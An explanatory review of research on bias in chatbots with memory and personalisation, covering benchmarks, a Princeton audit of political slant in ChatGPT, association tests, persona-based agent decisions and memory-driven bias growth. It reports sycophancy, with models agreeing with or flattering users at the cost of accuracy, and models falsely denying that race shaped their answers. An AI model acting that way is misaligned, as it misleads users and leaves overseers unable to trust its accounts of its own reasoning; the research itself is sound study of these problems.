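| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Scores also differed significantly between the two versions of the profile in seven models. Six of these did 1 to 5 points better with advantaged users. The seventh, Qwen2.5 7B, did 7 points better with disadvantaged users, the largest gap.

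For some models, having any profile mattered much more than which profile it was. Llama 3.2 90B lost 20 points with an advantaged profile and only 3 more with a disadvantaged one. Part of that loss may come from having any irrelevant text in the prompt, and a profile of something other than the user would help test this. The comparison between the two versions is less affected by this problem, because both contain a profile of the same person.

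In another experiment, three models advised users who described feelings such as anxiety about a presentation. The researchers gave the models user profiles that combined gender, age, religion and ethnicity, and scored the advice against experts' rankings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave significantly worse advice to women and non-binary users than to men, while a small Qwen model gave better advice to women and non-binary users. A developer therefore can't assume that its own model will have the same bias as another model, or that any bias will favor the same group.

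Fang and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training two small models on 500 examples that rewarded correct answers unaffected by the user's profile. In Gemma-2-2B, a 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became somewhat worse at following instructions. The models in the main experiment are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

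### Irrelevant details, fewer options and more agreement

Wang and colleagues used a set of tests called PRISK to look for three side effects of memory in 13 models. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a profile, with retrieved conversations, or with both. The profile had ten entries, including age, job, finances, health and preferences. The researchers invented the conversations so that they were close to the question's topic but didn't help answer it.

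The first side effect is irrelevant personalisation, such as mentioning someone's health in the answer to a maths problem. The researchers reworded questions from standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge to sound like a user's own. The right answers didn't depend on the user, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the added information. For other questions, a judge model rated how much needless personal detail each answer contained.

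The second is that users may hear about fewer options. The researchers combined 100 requests for advice with 50 fictional users and pooled all the suggestions, which came to about 20 per request. They marked the ones that would be useful to each user and calculated:

useful-item recall = useful options in the answer / all options useful to this user

If ten negotiating terms would help the manager and the chatbot mentions four, the recall is 0.4. Recall is a better measure than the number of suggestions, because a well-tailored answer leaves out useless ones. The researchers also compared how often answers omitted a useful option for one group and for everyone else. If stock options were missing for 50% of the women who could use them and 20% of the other users who could, the difference would be 30 percentage points.

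The third side effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or balanced. Some tests used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and checked whether the model sided with users who clearly were in the wrong. Other tests checked whether the model dropped a neutral position for one the user preferred.

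With personal information in the prompt, average scores worsened by 45.9% for irrelevant personalisation, 41.7% for narrowed options and 61.7% for sycophancy. These percentages measure how far the scores worsened, not how many answers had the problem. Accuracy on the standard test questions fell most in the set-ups with a profile.

PRISK's stored conversations were chosen to mislead the model into using them. Real memories will often be clearly irrelevant or helpful, so PRISK is better evidence of how models handle difficult cases than of how often users encounter these problems. The sycophancy score also counts movement towards the user's preferences as a fault. That is reasonable for a factual or moral question, but someone choosing a restaurant would want the answer to reflect their preferences.

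### When an old opinion comes back as evidence

Sycophancy is usually a response to something the user says in the current message, but a chatbot with memory can also defer to a remark from months ago. Suppose the manager once told the chatbot that employers never negotiate over holiday time, and later asks which terms employers are willing to discuss, without hinting at any view. If the chatbot retrieves his earlier remark and leaves holiday time off the list, he may take the omission as independent confirmation of his belief.

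Xiang and colleagues asked three models factual questions in two versions. One was neutral, and the other began with a natural-sounding memory that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. All three models were less accurate when the question included the memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest drop, from 56.1% correct to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the wrong claim rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

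Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factual questions also fell, from 49.1% to 30.6%, when the misleading memory was part of a longer conversation and the prompt included that full dialogue.

Deleting all opinions from memory would be too crude, because a user's taste should influence recommendations and an updated preference should replace the old one. The difficulty is deciding where a memory applies. In two of the benchmark's examples, a chatbot shouldn't omit required details from a team report just because the user likes concise writing, and it shouldn't rank the user's favourite laptop above one with better specifications.

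Earlier tests of memory were poorly suited to finding cases where a model relies on a memory it should ignore. In four tests that Xiang and colleagues examined, systems retrieved the right information and still answered wrongly in only 5.8% to 13.7% of cases. Most errors occurred because the system hadn't found the memory it needed. Developers who try to raise their scores on such tests will mainly improve retrieval, which does nothing to stop a model from using the wrong memories.

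### Memory the answer doesn't mention

Personalisation can affect a chatbot's answer even when the answer doesn't mention it. Chang and Chen reported this in 2026 in *Findings of EMNLP*, a language-processing conference publication, according to Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Searching answers for phrases such as "since you work in marketing" would therefore miss some of memory's influence. Users could allow for that influence more easily if a chatbot always told them when it had used a memory.

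ChatGPT's list of memory sources could help show what affected an answer, if it includes everything that did. Asking the model is less reliable because its reply may wrongly rule out an influence, as some models' replies did when Kantharuban and colleagues asked about race. Comparing answers with memory on and off doesn't rely on the model's explanation. The Princeton researchers used this method just before the 2026 US midterm elections.

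### The Princeton audit

Some earlier studies of political tailoring used invented users. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied how ChatGPT's answers changed when it was given a user's political orientation, including through its memory and custom instructions. *AI Pandering* (2026) had language models play users who hinted at their politics, and found that ChatGPT and Grok adapted to them within a single conversation. Invented users may express political views more clearly than most people do over months of everyday questions. The Princeton researchers used real people's ChatGPT accounts, including whatever those people had already told it.

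The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, participants reported their party, ideology, voting intentions and demographics in a survey. The researchers didn't share these answers with ChatGPT, so it could have picked up the participants' politics only from their accounts, where some may have stated their views and others may have left clues.

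Each participant then installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their own account and recorded the replies. The questions covered four subjects:

- the Senate candidates' positions, for example on corporate corruption;
- the current administration, such as the effects of its tariffs;
- whom to vote for, given an issue the user cared about most;
- local election news, such as what happened at a Trump rally.

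The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could measure how much answers varied by chance. Participants could read every answer and hide any part of it before sharing. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The judges received all four answers to a question in random order, with no label showing which had used memory.

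An answer with memory differed in slant from one without memory by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. The Center for Information Technology Policy summarises this as more partisan slant, but the measure shows only that the slant changed, not that it grew. In one of the center's examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for. The answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, so personalisation made it more balanced.

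More importantly, with memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale. This shift is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the overall difference.

The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The researchers give an example of how much memory can change a single answer. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory, but with memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

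Most of the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to an excerpt from the Center for Information Technology Policy that Nieman Lab published.

The results are preliminary. The researchers published them within days of the election, plan further experiments and warn that the numbers may change.

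### Whether such a small shift matters

A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is hard to notice in a single answer. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random answer with memory would lean further towards the user's side than a random answer without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. In *Tailored to you*, memory made no difference to how appropriate or competent participants found the chatbot, so users may not notice memory in general either.

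An average of 0.08 points could also come from a few large changes. If one answer in 36 moved three points towards the user's side, as the one in Michigan did, and the others stayed the same, the average would be about 0.08, and a few users would get openly partisan answers. If every answer moved by 0.08 points, no single answer would look biased. The published averages don't distinguish between these cases, which call for different remedies.

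If the shift is equally strong on both sides, it is unlikely to help one party much, because the changes would roughly cancel out across the electorate. But it would move Democrats and Republicans apart. A Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question would get answers that differ by an extra 0.20 standard deviations, or about 0.17 points. This is still small, but unlike random variation, it doesn't average out as a person asks more questions, because each answer leans slightly towards what the user already thinks.

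Many people could be affected. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded. It also cites research suggesting that conversations with chatbots can sway voters, but those conversations may have been much more one-sided than the answers in the audit. The audit didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. With the election only days away, many participants had probably already chosen a candidate, and a small push towards that choice would rarely change a vote. The effect could matter more earlier in a campaign, or for someone who leans towards a party but has doubts about its candidate.

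Some of the shift may be good tailoring. When someone asks whom to vote for, their values are relevant, and a chatbot that remembers those values can give a more useful answer. That reasoning doesn't apply to questions about what tariffs have done to the country or what happened at a rally, because the facts are the same whichever party the user supports. Memory changed the slant of answers most for questions about news, where users have the least reason to want tailoring.

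The audit may also understate the total effect of personalisation. Even with memory off, models can often see the user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison answers weren't entirely impersonal. To find out whether the shift affects voters, researchers could randomly assign people to use ChatGPT with memory on or off for several months before an election, then compare the two groups' votes and beliefs about the candidates.

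## Why stated views miss the bias, in people and in models

Suppose someone asks the marketing manager whether older people are worse at their jobs. He says no, although he has complained to his chatbot about older colleagues for months. His answer could fail to reveal a prejudice for several reasons.

A person may not report a bias because he is unaware of it. *Implicit association tests for all* (2026) explains that in 1995 the psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that past experience can leave people with attitudes they can't find by introspection and so can't report. He may also know what he thinks but want to look good. *Facing Empathy* (2026), a study of bias against people with facial differences, notes that people give flattering answers to please the researcher or to feel good about themselves, sometimes without realising it. Or he may sincerely believe that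 age doesn't matter but still favour younger people when he chooses in a hurry, so his answer correctly describes his considered view but is a poor guide to what he does.

An anonymous survey might get a franker answer from someone who wants to look good, but it wouldn't help with the other two problems.

Unawareness has the weakest support of the three. *Pressured to be proud?* (2025) quotes the psychologists Gawronski and Corneille, who found no evidence that indirect measures capture attitudes people are unaware of. Participants in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* also predicted their own test scores more accurately than other people did, so they weren't just relying on common knowledge of which stereotypes exist.

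### The Implicit Association Test

In the race version of this timed sorting test, white faces share a key with pleasant words in one task and with unpleasant words in the other. Someone who is faster at the first task gets a positive score, which researchers usually interpret as an automatic preference for white people. The score, called D, is the difference in average response time between the two tasks, divided by how much the person's response times vary. It ranges from −2 to 2.

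Researchers disagree even about whether a score of zero on the test is neutral. One group argued that the neutral point is about half a standard deviation higher, which would mean the test overstates the share of people with a pro-white preference by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues, who include the test's inventor, cite an analysis of 36 studies that supports zero as the neutral point.

Greenwald and colleagues also report that scores from two sittings of the test correlate at only 0.50 on average. About half of the variation in a single score therefore reflects something stable about the person, and the rest changes from one sitting to the next. One sitting is enough to compare the averages of large groups, but they say it can't diagnose an individual. They compare the test to blood pressure, which doctors measure repeatedly. Averaging eight tests per person over two years raised the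 reliability to 0.89.

The test's public website, Project Implicit, nevertheless used to tell visitors how biased they were. In *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, Cummins and Hussey (2025) resampled people's individual responses to estimate how precise such scores are.

| Score on the race test | Website's former label | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 |
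| 0.15 | Weak bias | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | Moderate bias | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | Strong bias | 0.36 to 0.94 |

A person with a "moderate" score could have almost no bias or a strong one. The website has since changed its feedback.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow for a lasting trait, because they cover only the noise within one sitting. The standard formula for the error in one person's score shows the difference:

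standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of scores across people, and r is the test's reliability. If SD is 0.4 and r is 0.80, the test's average consistency within a sitting, the error is 0.18 and the 95% interval is about ±0.35, close to those in the table. If r is instead 0.50, the reliability between sittings, the interval grows to about ±0.55.

The test also predicts other outcomes only weakly. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.079 between test scores and 250 outcomes. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, someone with an above-average score would be above average on a typical outcome about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The outcomes were self-reported, so the study can't show how well the test predicts unprompted behavior.

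Critics also doubt that the test measures anything separate from what people say. If it did, its scores should correlate more with another indirect measure than with self-ratings. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021) cites data showing the opposite. For race, the test correlated at 0.24 with another timed indirect measure and at 0.31 with self-ratings. For political orientation, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.63.

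The race test's defenders also have evidence. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* (2021) asked white Americans about a Black woman who sued a company for discriminating against her natural hairstyle. Their scores on the test helped predict how much they supported her, even after the researchers accounted for their stated attitudes. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* (2026) says the test predicts discrimination modestly, but adds that small effects can matter across a whole society.

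The test therefore gives some information about groups, but it couldn't establish that the manager is prejudiced against older people. Researchers still dispute whether people have a hidden bias distinct from the attitudes they can report.

### What a system can learn from quick choices

Companies rarely give their users association tests, but they do record what users click on. What people say they want is called their stated preference, and what their choices imply is their revealed preference. A recommendation system that learns from clicks relies on revealed preferences. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that this can go wrong when people choose quickly:

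1. People rely more on gut reactions when they choose quickly, and those reactions tend to favour their own group.
2. Quick choices therefore contain more bias than slow ones, including bias that people wouldn't want on reflection.
3. A system that sees only the choices mistakes this extra bias for a preference.
4. It ranks new items by how likely people are to choose them, so the bias affects what they see next.

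In the paper's model, the chance that someone clicks on a post depends on its value to them and on who wrote it:

probability of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b × g)))

Here u is the post's value to the user, and g is 1 if its author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise. The penalty b is larger when people choose quickly. If u is 2, the user clicks on a post from their own group 88% of the time. They click on an equally valuable post from another group 86% of the time if b is 0.1 and 80% if b is 0.3. The formula only makes sense for posts the user likes, because if u were negative, the penalty would make the user more likely to click on posts from other groups.

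Ranking can turn a small difference in choices into a large difference in what people see. Suppose users choose films 18.1% of the time when someone from their own group recommends them and 17.8% of the time otherwise. If the films are equally attractive in every other way, a system that sorts by these rates will put every film recommended by the user's own group above the rest. Such systems also pool data from many users, so some people's quick reactions can change the lists shown to people who don't react that way.

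To test the argument, Agan and colleagues asked 981 Americans to choose four films from recommendations by strangers. The strangers' names signaled race and gender, and the researchers assigned them at random, so differences between the films couldn't explain a preference for one group. Some participants had five minutes, a countdown in milliseconds and a warning that this wasn't much time. The others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty.

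Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender shared their race or gender. For unhurried participants, the paper reports a difference of 1.4 points in its text and 0.9 in its regression table, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for the same people. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked recommendations from a person's own group 2.7 places higher than others, while the other algorithm ranked them about one place higher.

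A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. Participants favoured their own group by 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 when unhurried, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Yet the algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured own-group recommendations by 3.3 places, compared with 1.9 for the one trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues conclude that algorithms can show bias that is too small to detect in the choices. But they trained only one algorithm per condition, and participants favoured their own group slightly more when unhurried, so the algorithms may have picked up chance patterns. Training many algorithms on resampled choices would show how much the rankings vary by chance.

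### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues next compared Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a separate survey, users said they thought more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to interact with. If quick choices produce more biased algorithms, News Feed should be the more biased of the two.

In the United States, 662 people shared their screens with interviewers, who recorded the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed and the apparent race of each poster. The participants rated how much they wanted to see each post. Among posts they rated equally, News Feed placed those by people of their own race 1.19 places higher. The researchers found no such bias in the friend suggestions shown to 436 of the participants, and could rule out an own-race advantage larger than about 0.19 places.

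They repeated the audit with 200 people in India, this time comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed ranked posts from the user's own religious group 1.11 places higher. They again detected no bias in friend suggestions, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

American participants gave similar ratings to posts from their own race and from others. The researchers hadn't told them that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people asked about its purpose guessed it, which makes it less likely that participants hid a preference. The News Feed gap also remained for posts from people outside the user's family.

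The audits can't isolate the effect of speed, because the two features differ in other ways. For instance, participants rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but rated suggested friends by familiarity. The film experiment is better evidence that speed matters, while the audits show a gap between rankings and stated preferences on a real platform.

The argument also assumes that slower choices are closer to what people really want. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know a person's true preferences, and a slow choice may be more guarded rather than better considered. The film experiment partly avoids this problem because participants were choosing something to watch, not answering questions about race.

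### From clicks to chatbot ratings

Chatbots can learn from quick judgements too. A user can give an answer a thumbs-up in a second, and developers can use these ratings in training. If the manager and thousands of others approve advice to join a "young, energetic team" without much thought, the model could learn to give this advice more often, even if few of them would defend it on reflection.

This is an inference from research on recommendation systems. Agan and colleagues' film algorithms used only ten pieces of information, including the recommender's race and gender, whereas people who rate a chatbot respond to a whole answer. Paid raters may also follow written guidelines and have more time, so the argument applies better to a quick thumbs-up than to careful comparisons. Training against stereotypes could also remove some of the effect. Researchers could test the inference directly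 by having people rate the same answers quickly or slowly, training a model on each set of ratings, and comparing the models' advice.

### What models answer and what their agents do

A model's answers about its own views can mislead even if the model isn't trying to look good. Training that rewards balanced answers to direct questions may be enough to cause this. Bai and colleagues' word-list test showed a gap between GPT-4's stated views and its behavior, and Kantharuban and colleagues found that models sometimes falsely denied that race had influenced their responses. Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that models also respond differently to African-American English and standard American English.

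Tests based on names or dialects don't work for groups that have no distinctive ones. Li and colleagues therefore had models make decisions as people from different groups. For each group, a model wrote 100 personas, each with a name, background and personality. It then had to decide as each persona whether to evacuate before a possible flood, join a protest against official advice, share a negative article about a political opponent, or train as an astronaut or a plumber. The researchers varied gender, race and political ideology separately, which gave 12 combinations of trait and decision.

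They also asked the models directly. For example, they told a model that someone had evacuated and asked for the person's most likely gender, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows the demographic parity difference (the gap between the highest and lowest group rates), averaged across the 12 combinations.

| Model | Asked directly | Agents' choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 0.808 | 0.069 |
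| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.741 | 0.549 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0.513 |
| GPT-4o | 0.083 | 0.549 |

GPT-4o's 0.083 comes from a single question about the politics of someone who joined the protest, which it answered "liberal" all 500 times. It showed essentially no gap on the other 11 questions. When acting as an agent, it showed significant gaps in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the protest scenario, 99 of 100 Asian personas followed the advice to stay away, while every Black and Native American persona joined.

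The rise in the last column doesn't necessarily mean that newer models absorbed more prejudice. GPT-3's agents mostly made the same choice whatever their persona, so the model may have been too weak to act out a stereotype. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The two columns also measure different things. A model could answer "unknown" to the direct question, but its agents had to choose. When a model wrote the personas for the flood scenario, the researchers asked it to describe how likely each person was to evacuate. A stereotype could enter through that description, and the agent would then only be following it. GPT-4o showed no significant gender or racial gap in the flood scenario when the personas were written without that question or when no personas were used.

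This makes the method less suitable for measuring bias in a single answer, but it may be relevant to chatbots with memory. Such a chatbot could also write a stereotype into its notes about a user and later act on those notes.

Some of the differences between the agents match real differences between people. Li and colleagues found enough research on people to make six predictions, such as that women evacuate more than men, and GPT-4o's agents matched the direction of all six. The researchers describe the models' gaps as "markedly amplified", but say they couldn't compare the sizes of the gaps with those in human studies. The evidence for exaggeration is mainly that entire groups of agents made the same choice.

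### An atlas of everyday decisions

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this method to ordinary life. They took activities from an American government survey of how people spend their time and used GPT-5.4 to turn them into choices between two reasonable actions. One choice was between giving a feverish child medicine and calling a nurse. Twenty personas from each group then chose.

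The atlas contains 506 cases in which groups chose significantly differently, drawn from 804 pairings of an activity with race, gender or political ideology. The researchers were searching for disparities, so this 63% rate is not an estimate of how many everyday decisions are biased. When a scenario produced no disparity, GPT-5.4 could write up to three replacements. With four attempts per pairing at the 5% significance level, chance alone could produce about 150 cases even if no groups truly differed.

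However, chance can't account for most of the atlas. The researchers reran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' choices kept the same relative order in 92.8% and 94.1% of them. Both models used personas that GPT-5.4 had written, so the reruns show that other models act on those descriptions similarly, but not whether they would write the same stereotypes themselves.

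Several patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. Non-binary personas tended to choose privacy, and all of them walked to a quieter, more distant restroom, for example. Only 25% of very conservative personas completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as a booking portal, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian personas.

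The effects of such choices could accumulate for a real user. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal contact. The agent might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, or talk to a police officer instead of opening a case. Each choice is reasonable, but the user would have fewer records to support a later refund or complaint. The same problem could affect a digital twin, a model instructed to answer or act as a particular real person. The twin might make choices that are typical of a stereotype instead of that person.

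The researchers also had 500 American adults compare pairs of cases and choose which one more urgently needed a review for bias. Participants who judged the same pair agreed 52.9% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. They gave more priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases where everyone in a group made the same choice. They gave the least priority to gender cases. One gender case, in which every non-binary persona made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one, ranked 276th out of 306.

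Reviewers sometimes accepted disparities because they matched familiar stereotypes. Female personas more often set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One reviewer objected that this made women seem scared of any visitor, while another thought it "definitely fits". Others rejected results because they went against a stereotype. When male personas called a child's caregiver more often than female ones, a reviewer wrote that the numbers seemed off because women are more attentive to children.

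In the written explanations, the researchers counted 28 comments that accepted a disparity as realistic, 40 that flagged a stereotype and 78 that flagged a disparity as arbitrary or distorted. Acceptance was a minority response, but it shows a weakness in relying on people to spot bias, because a reviewer who believes a stereotype may see nothing wrong with a model that repeats it.

### How safety training can widen the gap

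In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether alignment, the later stage of training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, can make indirect bias worse. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment.

The researchers wrote 9,232 matched direct and indirect prompts. A direct prompt asked how far the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". An indirect prompt asked it to pair the same words. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant traits, or words about guilt and innocence. On the direct prompts, alignment reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the indirect prompts, where random pairing would give 50%, alignment raised the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative words from 64.1% to 91.4%.

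The researchers suspected that the aligned model interpreted "black" and "white" as colours and so didn't treat the task as one about race. They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B:

1. They gave the model an indirect prompt and recorded its activation for "black" or "white".
2. They inserted that activation into a new question, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of each answer, and subtracted the rise for "race" from the rise for "color".

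A positive score means the activation suggests colour more than race. The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as the 0.189 it scored when the prompt explicitly mentioned colour. With names associated with Black and white people, it scored −0.345, so it could represent race when the context was clear. The model before alignment scored −0.022, close to neutral.

Sun, Mao and colleagues propose that the model avoids biased answers only when it represents a question as being about race. If so, strengthening that representation should reduce the bias. They replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with those from a prompt clearly about race, and the biased share of indirect answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 examples that used the words in a racial sense reduced the share to about 42%, slightly below the neutral 50%.

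The extra training also reduced bias on direct questions, but it could make the model less useful. After changes to all the layers, the model failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, up from 0.7%. With changes to only the earlier layers, the rate was 3.7%.

These experiments support the proposed mechanism, but only in a narrow setting. The 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of direct prompts after alignment, so it didn't show the same contrast as the 70B model. Some of the indirect answers may also have a non-racial explanation. A model that treats "black" as a colour may pair it with unpleasant words because the colour has negative associations in English. Sun, Mao and colleagues count any answer that someone could plausibly interpret as racial, whatever its cause. The word-list test by Bai and colleagues also used "black" and "white", so it may have the same ambiguity.

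When the researchers used names instead, the aligned 70B model linked Black people with the negative words 38.5% of the time, less often than chance. Confusion between race and colour therefore can't explain why names and pronouns changed the salary advice in the study by Born and colleagues.

### Hints that aren't names

*ImplicitBBQ* is newer evidence and avoids the colour problem. A question might mention that Person A has wrinkles and Person B has smooth skin, rather than stating that someone is old, and then ask who has trouble remembering things. If the rest of the text gives no clue, the correct answer is "unknown". The researchers started with 140 possible hints and kept the 60 that human annotators reliably linked to a group.

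Their bias score combines how often a model guesses with how stereotyped its guesses are:

bias = share of questions where it guesses × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

If a model guesses on 73% of questions and 71% of those guesses fit the stereotype, its score is about 0.31. A model scores zero if it always answers "unknown" or guesses in both directions equally often.

| Model | Correct "unknown", identity stated | Correct "unknown", identity hinted | Bias, identity stated | Bias, identity hinted |
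| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of eight open-weight models | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The three closed models also guessed more often when the question only hinted at identity. But their bias scores were small with either kind of question, so a large gap in bias isn't inevitable. The researchers tested these models on only 600 questions, however, and all three are cheaper models rather than their makers' most capable ones.

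The open-weight models guessed because of the hints, not the unusual format. When the researchers replaced the hints with irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, the models correctly answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably less biased. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest bias score, 0.39, while Mistral 7B scored 0.23.

Bias also varied by group. With hints, the open-weight models averaged 0.60 for caste, 0.43 for social class and 0.30 for age, but only 0.11 for religion. Adding safety instructions and five worked examples to the prompt lowered the overall average from 0.31 to 0.06, although the average for caste was still 0.23.

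The form of the question may explain why names affected salary advice but rarely led to stereotyped answers here. A question such as "Who is the criminal?" resembles a test for prejudice, and a model may have learned to answer it cautiously. A request for a salary target does not look like a test, and each answer seems reasonable until someone compares it with the answer for another name.

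## How a user's prejudice can grow through repeated use

Suppose the marketing manager asks his chatbot to repair a spreadsheet. He adds that an older colleague broke it, because people that age never learn new tools. The remark doesn't matter for the spreadsheet, but it could start a loop:

1. The chatbot's memory system stores the remark with the rest of the exchange.
2. Weeks later the manager wants a job advertisement, and the system retrieves the remark because it also concerns work.
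3. The chatbot writes an advertisement for a "digital native".
4. The manager reads it, finds nothing odd about it and becomes a little surer that older people can't keep up.
5. His next remark about an older colleague is harsher, and the system stores that one too.

The loop consists of the chatbot's behavior (storage, retrieval and the slanted answer) and the change in the manager's views. Researchers have tested these two parts separately, and mostly with different kinds of bias. Evidence for one part is little evidence for the other, because a chatbot could grow more prejudiced without persuading anyone.

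### A hundred turns with a prejudiced user

The February 2026 study by Ma and colleagues is the most direct test of the model's part in this process. They wrote 3,776 scenarios in which a model scores a person from 0 to 100, for example on expected salary, reliability as a borrower or fit with a company's culture. Matched versions of a scenario differ only in the person's group, which is defined by race, gender, income, age, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability or appearance.

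The researchers combined six models with three memory designs. Mem0 finds stored items by similarity search, LangMem sorts related memories into clusters, and Letta moves memories in and out of the prompt. A simulated user asked 100 exam questions. In different runs, GPT-5-nano rewrote none, 10%, 20% or 30% of them to carry a prejudice in the background. A question rewritten to carry a prejudice about age might describe a professional over 50 who fails at a task because he is stuck in his ways, and a younger colleague who completes it at once.

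After every 20 questions, the researchers had the model score people in the scenarios. The model could retrieve memories for this test, but the system didn't save the test to memory. The researchers measured bias with the generalised bias variance, which is the standard deviation of the groups' mean scores.

DeepSeek-V3.1's average bias rose by 5.65 points over 80 turns when it used Mem0 and 30% of questions were rewritten. Its published starting scores average about 7.2, so its bias grew by more than three quarters. The model was already far from neutral before any conversation, when it gave people aged 62 an average score of 59.9 and people aged 23 an average of 80.8.

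The 5.65-point change is measured from the start, so it includes any change that a memory full of harmless exam questions would also have caused. The prejudiced stories alone could have caused a smaller change.

### When one prejudice affects judgements of other groups

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues injected one prejudice at a time and tested for bias in all nine domains. Bias rose in 70.19% of the pairs in which the tested domain differed from that of the injected prejudice. For example, stories that blamed poor people's mistakes on laziness were often accompanied by lower hiring scores for racial minorities. The researchers conclude that the model generalises from one negative stereotype to others.

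Random variation alone would produce a rise in about half the pairs, so the 70% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The pairs also aren't fully independent. Because memory is empty at the start, all pairs in a domain share the same starting score, and if that score happened to be low, every injected prejudice would seem to raise bias there.

Age was an exception. Stories about older workers made the models much harsher towards older people but often reduced their other biases. Ma and colleagues suggest that these stories stress speed and adaptability, which leads a model to judge people by efficiency and pay less attention to traits such as religion. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the manager's remarks would mainly make his chatbot worse at judging older people.

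### Why a small model resisted, and whether closed models do

Llama 3.2 3B, by far the smallest of the open-weight models, picked up less bias than the larger ones. Ma and colleagues think it stayed closer to its original training because it was less sensitive to context. Larger models are better at adapting to whatever is in the prompt, including a user's outlook, which makes them more useful but also quicker to adopt a prejudice.

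That explanation is plausible, but one small model from one developer isn't enough evidence for a general rule about model size. If Llama makes little use of memories, it would also be more likely to fail to take into account that a user is vegetarian. Testing it with useful memories as well as prejudiced ones would show whether it resists prejudice or just makes little use of whatever it retrieves.

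Ma and colleagues also report that closed models, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, stayed relatively stable, and they suggest that companies with commercial products train their models more strictly for safety. Their own figures for Claude Haiku 3, another closed model, don't fit this well. With LangMem, its bias rose by 2.43 points, slightly more than DeepSeek's 2.31, but with Letta it rose by only 0.23. Because the model's stability depended on the memory design, a developer can't infer from the model alone how a chatbot with memory will behave.

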